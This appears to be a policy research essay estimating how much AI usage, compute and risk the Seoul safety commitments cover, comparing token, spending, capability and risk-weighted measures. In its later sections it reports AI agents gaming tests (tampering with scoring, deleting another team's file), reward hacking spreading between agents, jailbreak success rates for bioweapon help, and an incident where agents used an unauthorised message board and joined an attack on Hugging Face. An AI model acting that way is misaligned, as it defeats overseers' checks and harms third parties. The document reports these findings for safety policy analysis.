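| DeepInfra | 7.8% | 1.6% | 0.15 |
| Tencent | 12.5% | under 1% | under 0.06 |

When Amazon Bedrock, Google AI Studio, Microsoft's Azure and xAI are included, hosts that belong to signatories receive at least 77% of spending. The same companies, together with Nvidia, Cohere, MiniMax and Meta, account for only about 18% of tokens among the fifteen largest hosts. Vantage's separate page for Google lists $1.14 million for the same day instead of $3.63 million, but using the lower figure only reduces the 77% to 75%.

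The reversal comes from differences in price. A company's share of spending is its share of tokens multiplied by the ratio of its average price to the overall average. On OpenRouter that day, the overall average was about $0.68 per million tokens. OpenAI's average price was almost six times that, and DeepSeek's was less than a quarter of it.

Coverage of spending by developer is less exact, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google also host other companies' models. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google AI Studio and the Claude Platform on AWS, which sell signatories' models, receive 55% of spending. Excluding the 3.9% that goes to DeepSeek's own service puts the upper limit at 96%. Coverage is therefore between 55% and 96%, and the lower figure is almost twice the 29% for tokens. The 55% is the same under the stricter test, because all the companies it counts have published frameworks.

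Some non-signatories sell expensive work. *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (刘, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro took 10.1% of spending on writing code, second to Claude Opus 5.5 at 22%. DeepSeek's most popular model came sixth with 5.2%.

Spending can also be a steadier measure of coverage than tokens, even when companies' shares of it change. Google's share of combined spending on its own and Anthropic's models was between 20% and 30% for much of October and reached 51.5% on one day at the end of November, according to Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026). Both companies have signed the commitments, so a shift in spending from one to the other doesn't change coverage.

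### How far to trust one platform

OpenRouter handles about 34 trillion tokens a day, which is 8% of the spring estimate of world use. If world use has kept growing tenfold a year since May, its share is closer to 2%.

The coverage of OpenRouter's rankings is a bigger problem than their size. As 刘 points out, they leave out developers' own interfaces, cloud platforms, private installations and consumer apps. ChatGPT and the Doubao app are therefore absent. ByteDance, which on the disclosed figures processes more tokens than any other non-signatory, has no model in OpenRouter's top ten.

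OpenRouter's customers are also probably quicker than most to move to a cheaper model, because people come to OpenRouter to compare models and switch between them. A bank with an OpenAI contract has little reason to use it. Tunguz, an investor who analysed OpenRouter's data, notes that open models are still only a fraction of all inference. This suggests that 29% is too low as a worldwide estimate, but it doesn't show by how much.

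Companies sometimes test an unreleased model on OpenRouter under an invented name. The developers of these "stealth" models can't be identified, so an analyst cannot tell whether they have signed the commitments. On 26 August, stealth models handled 4 trillion tokens, more than a fifth of the day's total in Vantage's estimates.

### Developer or host

The company that serves an open-weight model is often not the one that trained it. In the last full week of November, one DeepSeek model accounted for 40% of OpenRouter's tokens. DeepSeek's own servers handled only 16.7% of tokens on 27 November, so other companies probably served most of the model's traffic.

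Three rules for assigning those tokens are possible.

| Case | By developer | By host | Both must have signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu's model on Zhipu's servers | covered | covered | covered |
| Zhipu's model on DeepInfra's servers | covered | not covered | not covered |
| DeepSeek's model on Microsoft's servers | not covered | covered | not covered |
| Claude on Google's servers | covered | covered | covered |

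The Seoul text favors assigning tokens to the developer, which also makes practical sense because if Zhipu tests a model for severe risks before release, the results apply to every copy. The argument for assigning them to the host is that only the host can watch what customers ask for, block a dangerous request or switch the model off. DeepInfra could do all of this for the copies of Zhipu's models that it runs, but it has made no safety commitments.

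I would base the headline figure on whether the developer has signed, and report beside it the share of tokens for which both the developer and the host have signed. The difference between the two figures shows how much of the coverage rests only on tests before release. Counting only the host's signature is hard to justify, because DeepSeek's models would count as covered whenever a signatory hosted them. Coverage would also depend on commercial arrangements that change from week to week. In Vantage's late November update, Tencent's share as a host fell by 34 percentage points, while DeepSeek's rose by 13.

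Tokens are also harder to attribute when one company builds its model on another's. Gordon reports that the coding company Cursor based its Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and at first did not mention it. Neither company has signed, so coverage is the same whichever is credited with the tokens. But if a signatory built a product on a non-signatory's weights without saying so, its tokens could enter the numerator unnoticed.

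### Small models with large traffic

Limiting the numerator to frontier models, as the Seoul text suggests, greatly affects the coverage figure for OpenRouter. Five of the top ten models there have "Flash" in their names, a label for light, cheap versions, and these five process 79% of the top ten's tokens.

Claude Opus 5.5 is the only signatory model in the top ten that is also near the top of Artificial Analysis' capability ranking. If it alone counts as a frontier model, coverage is 9.82 / 147.11, or 7%. Limiting the denominator to strong models as well raises coverage to 66% (9.82 / 14.80) if they include Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the next strongest of the ten in that ranking, and to 100% if they include only Opus 5.5.

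The 7% figure measures how much of this traffic the commitments reach. It is low mainly because most people don't need the best model for most tasks, and it would stay low even if every developer signed. Either the 29% or the 66% figure is more useful for comparing signatories with non-signatories, as long as the analyst applies the same rule to both groups.

### Three repairs

The simplest fix is to count only output tokens, which excludes the text that agents reread. On Google's cloud in late November, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Sonnet 5.5 processed similar totals, which Vantage estimates at 70.1 billion and 59.3 billion tokens a day. But output made up 5.4% of Argon's tokens and 1.6% of Sonnet's, so Argon produced about four times as many output tokens.

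Processing input still takes computing, which a count of output tokens ignores. Epoch AI modelled how fast the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could run Kimi K2.6. They could generate 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 of output, but only 500 million with 128,000 input tokens for every 1,000 of output. The computing used per output token therefore varies by a factor of 40. Counting input and output together, the rates are 180 billion and 65 billion tokens a second, less than a threefold difference. For long requests, the combined count, though crude, is therefore a better measure of computing than the output count.

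The second repair weights each token by the computation it takes. This is about two operations for each parameter the model uses on that token (its active parameters), leaving aside the extra work that long contexts bring. Two models in the top ten show how much this weighting can change coverage. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 55 billion active parameters, according to its listing on OpenRouter. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) notes that Tencent gives 12 billion for Hy4 flash. Nvidia has signed and Tencent has not. If these two models were the entire market, coverage would be as follows.

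| Weight | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Hy4 flash | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 4.56 trillion | 8.55 trillion | 35% |
| Computation | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 71% |
| Money | nothing (free version) | more than nothing | 0% |

Computation is the closest of these to the amount of work done, but estimating it requires the number of active parameters, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish for their models. Operations are also an imperfect guide to how long chips are busy, because reading input is limited by how fast a chip calculates, while writing output is limited by how fast it can fetch data from memory. In Epoch AI's model, before adjustments for real-world inefficiency, a rack serving 869 users takes 0.9 seconds to read 8,000 tokens for each user and 1.3 seconds to write 1,000, so an output token takes about 12 times as long as an input token.

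The third repair uses prices, which are public and reflect some of these differences. Gemini 4 Neon, for instance, costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and hosts usually charge less for cached text. But prices also include profit. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of what it charges for GPT models, while Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 close to cost. On that guess, a dollar spent on Kimi buys about twice as much computing as a dollar spent on GPT, so weighting by money overstates the signatories' share of computing. It also leaves out free models.

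Prices also fall over time. EconoTimes reports that paid token use on OpenRouter grew 44-fold between early January and mid-November, while spending grew 7.6-fold and the average price fell by 83%. A company that halves its prices and sells twice as many tokens looks no larger when measured by revenue, even though its models do twice as much work.

Of the three, I would choose computation if developers published active parameters, even in broad ranges. Until they do, the most practical correction is to use spending and report the token figure beside it. The 29% and 77% figures come from different weeks and use different attribution rules, but most of the gap between them is due to price, and no choice of week would close it.

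## Weighting use by risk

A token count gives equal weight to a million tokens of recipe advice and a million tokens of malware. Risk-weighted use instead weights each unit of use by the severe harm it is expected to cause, so a little help with a pathogen can count for more than a lot of recipe advice.

This denominator best matches the purpose of the Seoul commitments. It is also the hardest to calculate, because the chance that a given use ends in disaster is mostly guesswork. In the invented example below, the same usage data gives coverage anywhere from 39% to 94%, depending on the risk estimates.

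### The formula

For each developer, an analyst multiplies three quantities in each risk domain and adds up the results:

risk = Σ (amount of use × probability of severe harm per unit of use × severity)

The domains might be biology, cyberattacks and autonomous action (harm an AI agent does without anyone asking for it). A developer's risk then replaces *w* in the coverage formula.

Suppose a developer handles 2 million biology conversations a year, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of contributing to an outbreak that kills 100,000 people. The expected yearly toll is 0.002 outbreaks, or 200 deaths. The developer also handles 50 million coding sessions a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a cyberattack that costs $2 million, for an expected loss of $100 million. Adding the two risks requires putting a dollar value on a death. At $10 million per death, biology accounts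 for $2 billion in expected losses, 20 times as much as coding, though it makes up only about 4% of the sessions.

The probability should include only harm that would not have happened without the model. Otherwise, when a chatbot repeats a textbook, the probability would include harm that people could have caused using the textbook alone.

For deliberate misuse, the probability is the product of three others: the chance that a request is malicious, the chance that it gets past the safeguards, and the chance that the help leads to severe harm. Each part of the calculation needs different evidence.

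| Quantity | Possible source | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Use in each domain | Usage studies by task | They sort by type of work, not by danger |
| Malicious requests | Developers' misuse reports | They include only what the developer caught |
| Requests that get past safeguards | Tests by paid or volunteer attackers | Testers may not behave like criminals |
| Harm that follows from the help | Capability evaluations | A test covers only part of a real attack |
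| Severity | Incident databases | The worst harms have not happened yet |

### What people use AI for

Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with its Claude models by the job task they resemble. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from 5 to 12 February on its Claude.ai chat service and its API, the interface for software developers. Computer and mathematical tasks, such as coding, made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai. The ten most common tasks there accounted for 19%, down from 24% in November, partly because coding was moving to the API. On the API, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, splits a job into many small calls, and the index labels each call as a distinct task.

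OpenAI and a Harvard economist studied how people use ChatGPT. *What ChatGPT Users Want* describes the sample as 1.58 million messages that logged-in adults on consumer plans sent between May 2024 and July 2025. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives the topic shares as 29% practical guidance, 24% seeking information, 24% writing and 4.2% programming.

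Coding is therefore about eight times as common in the Claude sample as in the ChatGPT one, although the dates and categories differ. An analyst who assumed that cyber risk rises with coding would give a Claude conversation much more weight than a ChatGPT message. But the total number of messages also matters, because 4.2% of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages is still 105 million.

Neither study sorts use by danger. Writing ransomware and repairing a payroll system could both be counted as programming. The ChatGPT data also omit much of the work that agents do. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the series to September 2026 but still excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent technical use, and its update for the first quarter of 2026 said that Codex was probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT.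 A falling share of coding in such data could mean that coding had become more autonomous, which would raise the risk.

The June edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) includes a measure closer to risk, a rating from 1 to 5 of how much Claude decided for itself. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than sessions in Anthropic's chat and office products. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more when doing the same kind of task. For example, producing a blog post took a median of 13 rounds of conversation in chat but only one human prompt in Claude Code. Outside Claude Code, types of output with more autonomy also tended to use more tokens (correlation 0.68), so a plain token count already gives some extra weight to autonomous work.

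Both companies have signed the Seoul commitments. Without similar data from ByteDance or DeepSeek, an analyst has to assume that their users use AI in much the same ways.

### What goes wrong, and how badly

Misuse reports have the opposite bias from usage studies, because they cover almost only dangerous use. The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with regular reports on malicious uses it has disrupted. Treating these reports as a rate of misuse would penalise OpenAI for investigating, since a developer that never searched its logs would report no misuse. Once people download a model, its developer has no logs of what they do with it.

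Incident databases have a similar problem. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving AI agents, drawn from public posts on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News and sorted by a language model. Programmers post complaints on these sites, so tools popular with programmers may look more dangerous than others. Nobody knows how many sessions produced these reports, so the reports can't be used to estimate the probability of misbehavior.

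The database rates the severity of nearly all its reports, so we can see how much the choice of scale matters. An even scale counts negligible harm as 0, minor harm as 1, significant harm as 2 and severe harm as 3. A steep scale counts minor harm as 1, significant harm as 10 and severe harm as 100.

| Rating | Reports | Share of total harm, even scale | Share of total harm, steep scale |
|---|---|---|---|
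| Severe | 121 | 12% | 62% |
| Significant | 618 | 42% | 31% |
| Minor | 1,373 | 46% | 7% |
| Negligible | 1,468 | 0% | 0% |

The same 121 severe reports account for about an eighth of the harm on one scale and well over half on the other. "Severe" here means something irreversible or critical, which could be a deleted database, so a scale that included pandemics would have to extend much further.

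Capability evaluations concern harms that have not occurred. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working exploits for them, for less than $50 a run in the cheapest cases. This is good evidence of what an attacker could do with the model, but not of how many attackers would try or how many would get past its safeguards.

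### One set of usage data, three sets of weights

The usage figures in this example are invented, and they stay the same throughout.

| Domain | Signatories' use | Others' use | Signatories' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| Cyber | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Autonomous action | 210 | 90 | 70% |
| Total | 296 | 114 | 72% |

Each weight is probability times severity, for one unit of use.

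| Assumption | Weights (biology, cyber, autonomous) | Signatories' risk | Others' risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and cyber equally risky | 10, 10, 1 | 1,070 | 330 | 76% |
| Biology 100 times riskier than that | 1,000, 10, 1 | 7,010 | 4,290 | 62% |
| As in the first row, but others' use is five times as likely to cause harm | 10, 10, 1 for signatories; 50, 50, 5 for others | 1,070 | 1,650 | 39% |

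Making biology 100 times riskier lowers coverage by 14 points. Making the other developers' use five times as dangerous lowers it by 37.

The reason is that weights which apply equally to every developer only average the shares in the last column of the usage table. However extreme they are, the result has to lie between 60% and 80%. A difference between developers has no such limit. If coverage is *C* when everyone's use is equally dangerous, and the others' use is really *m* times as dangerous, coverage becomes

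C / (C + m(1 − C))

With *C* at 76%, setting *m* to 5 gives 39%. Setting it to one-fifth gives 94%.

It isn't clear whether *m* is above or below 1. Non-signatories' best models are mostly weaker than the leading signatories' models, which suggests a value below 1. But several of those models have open weights, so users can remove their safeguards, which suggests a value above 1. Estimating *m* may therefore matter more than working out how a pandemic compares with a cyberattack.

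### Test results as weights

Safety tests may show differences between developers. On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own tests, one of which measures how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary to reach the goal. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

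The table combines results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with others that Faisal reports.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | yes |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | yes |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% | yes |
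| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% | yes |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | yes |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and both belong to signatories. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so even one weight per company would be too coarse. Four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) names Nvidia, Zhipu and Moonshot among the developers of the open-weight models near the bottom. Of these three, only Moonshot has not signed.

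Using these rates as weights would change coverage a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro are the two strongest models in OpenRouter's early December top ten, and Opus 5.5, the signatory's model, accounts for 66% of their combined tokens. Suppose the Kimi model's cheating rate is within the range of the four open-weight models. Multiplying each model's tokens by its cheating rate then gives coverage of 33% at the lower end of that range and 15% at the upper end. Including the confidence interval for Opus 5.5's rate, 1.2% to 7.8%, widens the result to between 5% and 48%.

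Even exact cheating rates would not give the probability of harm, because researchers choose scenarios in which an agent can cheat, and most daily work may offer fewer chances. Most cheating also does little damage. To use the formula, an analyst would need to know how often an agent has a chance to cheat, what it can access, and how much damage a mistake could do. A model that cheats in half of all runs but can only edit a draft may be safer than one that cheats in 1% of runs and controls a bank's servers.

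The rates also depend heavily on the test. In cyber tests that AISI published in July, each model made 475 runs, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse in METR's software tests, with the highest rate on record for a publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Within months, newer OpenAI models had the four lowest rates at Gray Swan, so weights based on the summer's results would already have been out of date.

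Cheating also distorts capability evaluations, which are another input to the formula. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating.

How often models cheat also depends on their instructions and on what they see other agents do. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) checked 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 hacking tasks. Under the normal prompt, 37.1% of the successful attempts involved cheating. An earlier US government audit had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from a similar benchmark, though that figure included failed attempts. Increasingly stern warnings reduced the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but increased it in four models. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward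 Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reported 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. The share was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed.

An analyst cannot fill in missing cheating rates from a capability ranking either, because cheating depends substantially on how a developer trained the model, "and not just raw capability", according to AISI's view as quoted by The Decoder. Asking the models is also not enough, since AISI found that they described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time.

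Misuse needs separate tests, because a model that behaves well by default may still help a determined attacker. Gray Swan found that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons broke through the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9% of the time and those of Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% of the time. On those figures, Neon looks about twice as risky. But if an attacker makes 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 77% for Astra and 96% for Neon, which is hardly a difference at all. The right weight depends on how persistent attackers are. (A break is also not a weapon, since the attacker still has to make and use one.)

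The models rank differently again on indirect prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or document hijack an agent. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting it. A single safety score for each developer would hide these differences, so test results are best applied only to the domain they come from.

### The mitigation paradox

Suppose two developers have the same amount of use and the same hazard, so each starts with 100 units of risk. One has signed the commitments and cuts its risk by 90%, while the other has not signed and does nothing to reduce its risk.

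| | Signatory | Non-signatory | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk before safeguards | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| Risk after safeguards | 10 | 100 | 110 | 9% |

The signatory's safeguards have cut total risk by 45%, but coverage measured after safeguards has dropped from 50% to 9%. If the signatory had eliminated its risk, coverage would be zero. If it let its safeguards weaken until they removed only half its risk, coverage would rise to 50 out of 150, or 33%. A government trying to raise this figure would therefore have an incentive to encourage signatories to neglect their safeguards.

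Risk before safeguards is the right basis for measuring how much of the problem the commitments cover. That is what people usually mean by coverage, and the figure doesn't fall when signatories improve their safeguards. Decisions about where to act next should instead be based on risk after safeguards. In the example, the company that hasn't signed accounts for 91% of the remaining risk, so further improvements at the signatory could achieve little. Coverage weighted this way would be more clearly called the signatories' share of remaining risk.

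To measure success, which neither figure does, an analyst needs the reduction in total risk (45% here) and some idea of how much of it would have happened without the commitments. A signatory may install safeguards anyway because a law requires them or customers want them.

Risk falls by less if attackers move to another developer. If half of the 90 units that the signatory prevents reappear at the other developer, the final risks are 10 for the signatory and 145 for the other developer. Total risk then falls by 22.5% instead of 45%, and the signatory's share of the remaining risk is 6%. Coverage measured before safeguards is still 50%, so it does not reflect this shift.

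The 90% cut is also generous to signatories as a group. In its July 2026 grades, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+, the highest of nine companies, and gave xAI and Mistral an F, though all three have signed. Zhipu, a signatory, scored 0.88 out of a possible 4.3, almost the same as the 0.87 for Alibaba, which hasn't signed. The grades measure safety practices, not risk, but they fit poorly with the assumption that signing reduces risk by a standard amount.

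It is easy to mix the two bases by mistake when using real data. Evaluations of a model's full capabilities estimate risk before safeguards, while attacks on a public chatbot estimate risk after them. Using the first kind for DeepSeek and the second for OpenAI would make DeepSeek, the non-signatory, look riskier even if the two models were identical. The two bases give closer results for open-weight models, because someone who downloads a model can often remove its safeguards.

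### When a share is the wrong measure

If each developer *i* has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the events are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − Π(1 − p)

where Π means multiplying the terms for all developers together. Every developer has to avoid disaster for the world to avoid it.

Suppose ten developers have equal use. Nine have signed voluntary safety commitments, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The tenth has not signed, and its chance is 10%. Coverage by use is 90%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999^9 × 0.9, or 10.8%. Making the nine signatories perfectly safe would lower that chance only to 10%, while making the tenth developer as safe as the other nine are now would lower it to 1%.

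Risk weighting does reveal this problem. The signatories account for 0.9 of the 10.9 percentage points of risk, so risk-weighted coverage is 8%. With probabilities this small, adding gives almost the same answer as multiplying, so the shares are accurate enough.

But risk weighting still produces a share, which gives no information about the level of risk. Suppose that signatories account for 18 percentage points of annual catastrophe risk and non-signatories for 2. Coverage is 90%, as it would be if the figures were 1.8 and 0.2. If the signatories eliminate their part of the risk, the chance of a catastrophe over the next ten years is 18% in the first case and 2% in the second. Most governments would want to know which case they were in, and they can't learn that from the coverage figure.

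Treating developers' failures as independent is also a convenient assumption. Ten developers with a 1% chance each produce a 9.6% chance of at least one catastrophe if their failures are unrelated, but only 1% if they all fail together or not at all. Developers share training methods and learn from each other's models, so the real figure is presumably somewhere in between. Failures do cluster among agents, at least. In networks of 256 agents that Vaid set up, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

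One could reply that most harms from AI, such as frauds, stolen passwords and deleted files, accumulate over many incidents, so preventing only some of them is still worthwhile. If signatories account for 90% of such harm and prevent 90% of their share, total harm falls by 81%. In the incident database, only 3.4% of the reports involve severe harm, and none of its categories is a catastrophe in the sense used here.

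The reply is correct for those harms and for many cyberattacks, which vary widely in severity. It is weaker for the Seoul commitments, which focus entirely on severe risk. A risk-weighted share is a reasonable summary for fraud or ordinary cybercrime, but the remaining probability of harm matters more than any share for engineered pandemics or loss of control over AI systems. If nobody can estimate that probability, a list of the capable developers that haven't signed would be more useful than a percentage.

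### Use inside AI companies

AI companies use their own models heavily, often before anyone else can, and this use barely appears in the other measures. Meta's employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 2 trillion a day, which is less than half a percent of the spring estimate for the world. Much of Meta's use was probably routine office work and coding.

A small amount of internal use can still do harm outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had managed to use an unauthorised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seem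 mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. None was a customer's agent, so a count of users or public traffic would not include the incident.

Using AI to do AI research may carry more risk than anything else a developer does with its models. If AI speeds up the research, dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, leaving everyone less time to prepare. Flaws in a model could also pass to a successor it helps to train. Neither risk depends much on how many tokens the work takes.

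METR, which assessed the acceleration of AI research at Anthropic in October 2026, also reports that models' research abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. That makes it difficult to estimate the probability of either risk.

Companies' own risk estimates are not a ready substitute. METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in February and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up the research before it could do all of it.

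Output figures can mislead in the other direction. Kwa, who works at METR, argues that the growth in Anthropic's code output overstates how much its research has sped up. If researchers spend half their time coding and half on work that AI doesn't speed up, even instantaneous coding would at most double the speed of research, however much code they produced. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

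How much including internal use changes coverage depends on the risk of an internal token relative to a public one, which nobody knows. Suppose internal use is 0.5% of all tokens, all of it at signatories, and coverage of public use is 60%. If an internal token carries the same risk as a public one, including internal use makes almost no difference. If it carries 200 times the risk, internal use accounts for about half of the risk-weighted total, and coverage rises to about 80%.

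That 80% is coverage before safeguards, and signatories' safeguards may be least complete for internal use. Under the Seoul text, signatories commit to assessment during training only "as appropriate". The Future of Life Institute praised Google DeepMind for adding internal use to its safety framework, and it advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before a model is widely used at the company instead of afterwards.

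## The Seoul commitments and later pledges under each measure

The twenty Seoul signatories include every developer at the very top of the capability rankings. They have about three-quarters of chatbot users, but less than a third of the tokens in OpenRouter's top ten. The table lists the main estimates, with two rows each for capability, compute and tokens, because a choice within one of these measures can change the result as much as switching measures.

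| Measure | Coverage | Date | Quality of the data | Uncovered developers that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: developers within 3 months of the leader | 100% | December 2026 | Good | None |
| Capability: developers within 12 months | 63% | December 2026 | Fair; pieced together from several rankings | Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba |
| Training compute: FLOP in runs above 10^25 | 96% | mid-2025 | Poor; old, with mostly rough estimates | ByteDance, Huawei, Aramco |
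| Compute in use for any purpose | at least 38% | end of 2025 | Fair for five developers, poor for everyone else | Mostly unidentified |
| Users of five chatbots | 75% (68–82%) | May to December 2026 | Fair; companies define users differently | ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek |
| Tokens worldwide | 46–73% | spring 2026 | Poor; depends on one rough world total | ByteDance |
| Tokens in OpenRouter's top ten | 29% | December 2026 | Good, but for one small marketplace | DeepSeek |
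| Risk-weighted use | no estimate | | Almost none | Probably DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which release strong open-weight models |

Counting only signatories that have published a safety framework lowers the 12-month capability figure to 50% and the OpenRouter figure to 15%. The figures for users and for compute in use do not change.

The figures date from up to eighteen months apart, which matters most for tokens. In December 2025, signatories had made all nine of the most-used models on OpenRouter. Comparing 96% of training FLOP in mid-2025 with 29% of OpenRouter tokens in late 2026 therefore exaggerates the difference between the two measures, because part of it reflects changes over time.

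### Who signs

The rows also cover different lists of developers. To see the effect of the weights alone, take the eight developers within 12 months of the leader, five of which have signed. By count, coverage is 63%. Weighted by chatbot users, using the services with recent figures, it is 88%, because ChatGPT and Gemini are much larger than Qwen and DeepSeek. Weighted by tokens in OpenRouter's top ten, it is 26%. The three outsiders average 32 trillion tokens a week there, and the five signatories average less than 7 trillion. (The 88% falls to 75% once ByteDance, which has no model in the 12-month band, is on the list.)

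Signing correlates with frontier capability and large training budgets, and much less with token volume. A good part of this pattern reflects geography, since nearly all the significant non-signatories are Chinese. Their absence barely lowers coverage measured by compute, because Chinese companies own so few chips, but it greatly lowers coverage measured by use.

The gap could have narrowed in early 2025. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) presented that February's Paris summit as an opportunity for American and Chinese companies to agree on safety measures. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul list that month, and MLex (2025) called this a significant increase in Chinese representation. It was significant by count, as the number of Chinese signatories rose from one to three, but in OpenRouter's latest top ten, MiniMax contributes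 only 3 percentage points of coverage and 01.AI contributes none.

### One signature more or less

The next table shows how many percentage points coverage would gain if ByteDance, DeepSeek or Alibaba signed, and how many it would lose without xAI or Anthropic. Each column changes only one company's status. A zero means the company has nothing large enough to count in that denominator.

| Measure | Now | ByteDance joins | DeepSeek joins | Alibaba joins | xAI leaves | Anthropic leaves |
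|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 3 months | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −33 |
| Capability, 12 months | 63% | 0 | +12.5 | +12.5 | 0 | −12.5 |
| FLOP in large training runs | 96% | under +4 | 0 | 0 | −39 | −12 or more |
| Compute in use | 38% | +5 at most | +5 at most | +5 at most | −4 | −7 |
| Users | 75% | +14 | +4 | +6 | no usable data | no usable data |
| Tokens worldwide | 46–73% | +27 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
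| OpenRouter tokens | 29% | 0 | +62 | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| Risk-weighted use | no estimate | up | up | up | down | down |

ByteDance would add more coverage than any other new signatory, whether measured by users or by tokens worldwide. Its 120 trillion tokens a day would become covered, which would raise both limits of the token range by 120/440, to 74% and 100%. DeepSeek and Alibaba have no comparable totals, but what they process in China can't exceed the national total minus ByteDance's tokens. That leaves 20 to 40 trillion tokens a day for all other developers in the country combined, or 5% to 9% of the estimated world total.

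On OpenRouter, DeepSeek's signature would raise coverage from 29% to 91%, while ByteDance's would not change it. When coverage is measured by spending on the platform, DeepSeek's own service would add only about 4 points. Losing Anthropic would lower coverage by about 24 points measured by spending, but by 7 measured by tokens.

If the denominator is the number of developers within 12 months of the frontier in capability, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot would each add the same coverage by signing, because each is one of eight developers. With a six-month cutoff, Moonshot is the only one of the three that might count. If the denominator is the chips that companies own, Oracle would add the most coverage, because it holds 4% or 5% of the world's AI computing power, even though it has no frontier model for the commitments to cover.

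The compute figures for the Chinese companies are upper limits based on the chips that all Chinese companies own. They exclude chips rented abroad, for which there is no total, so ByteDance's true effect could be larger.

A new signature can add no more than the share still uncovered. On the narrow capability measure that share is zero, so a government judging its success by it would have no reason to recruit anyone and a strong reason to keep Anthropic. Under risk weighting, the uncovered share in the invented example ran from 6% to 61%, depending on the assumptions. If DeepSeek accounted for half of that share, its signature would add between 3 and about 30 percentage points.

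SpaceX has absorbed xAI, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists SpaceX instead of xAI among the six companies in September's White House accord. An analyst who decided that xAI's Seoul signature had lapsed with the merger would have to make the subtractions in the xAI column. The 4-point loss by compute is probably too high now that xAI has agreed to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

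### The White House accord

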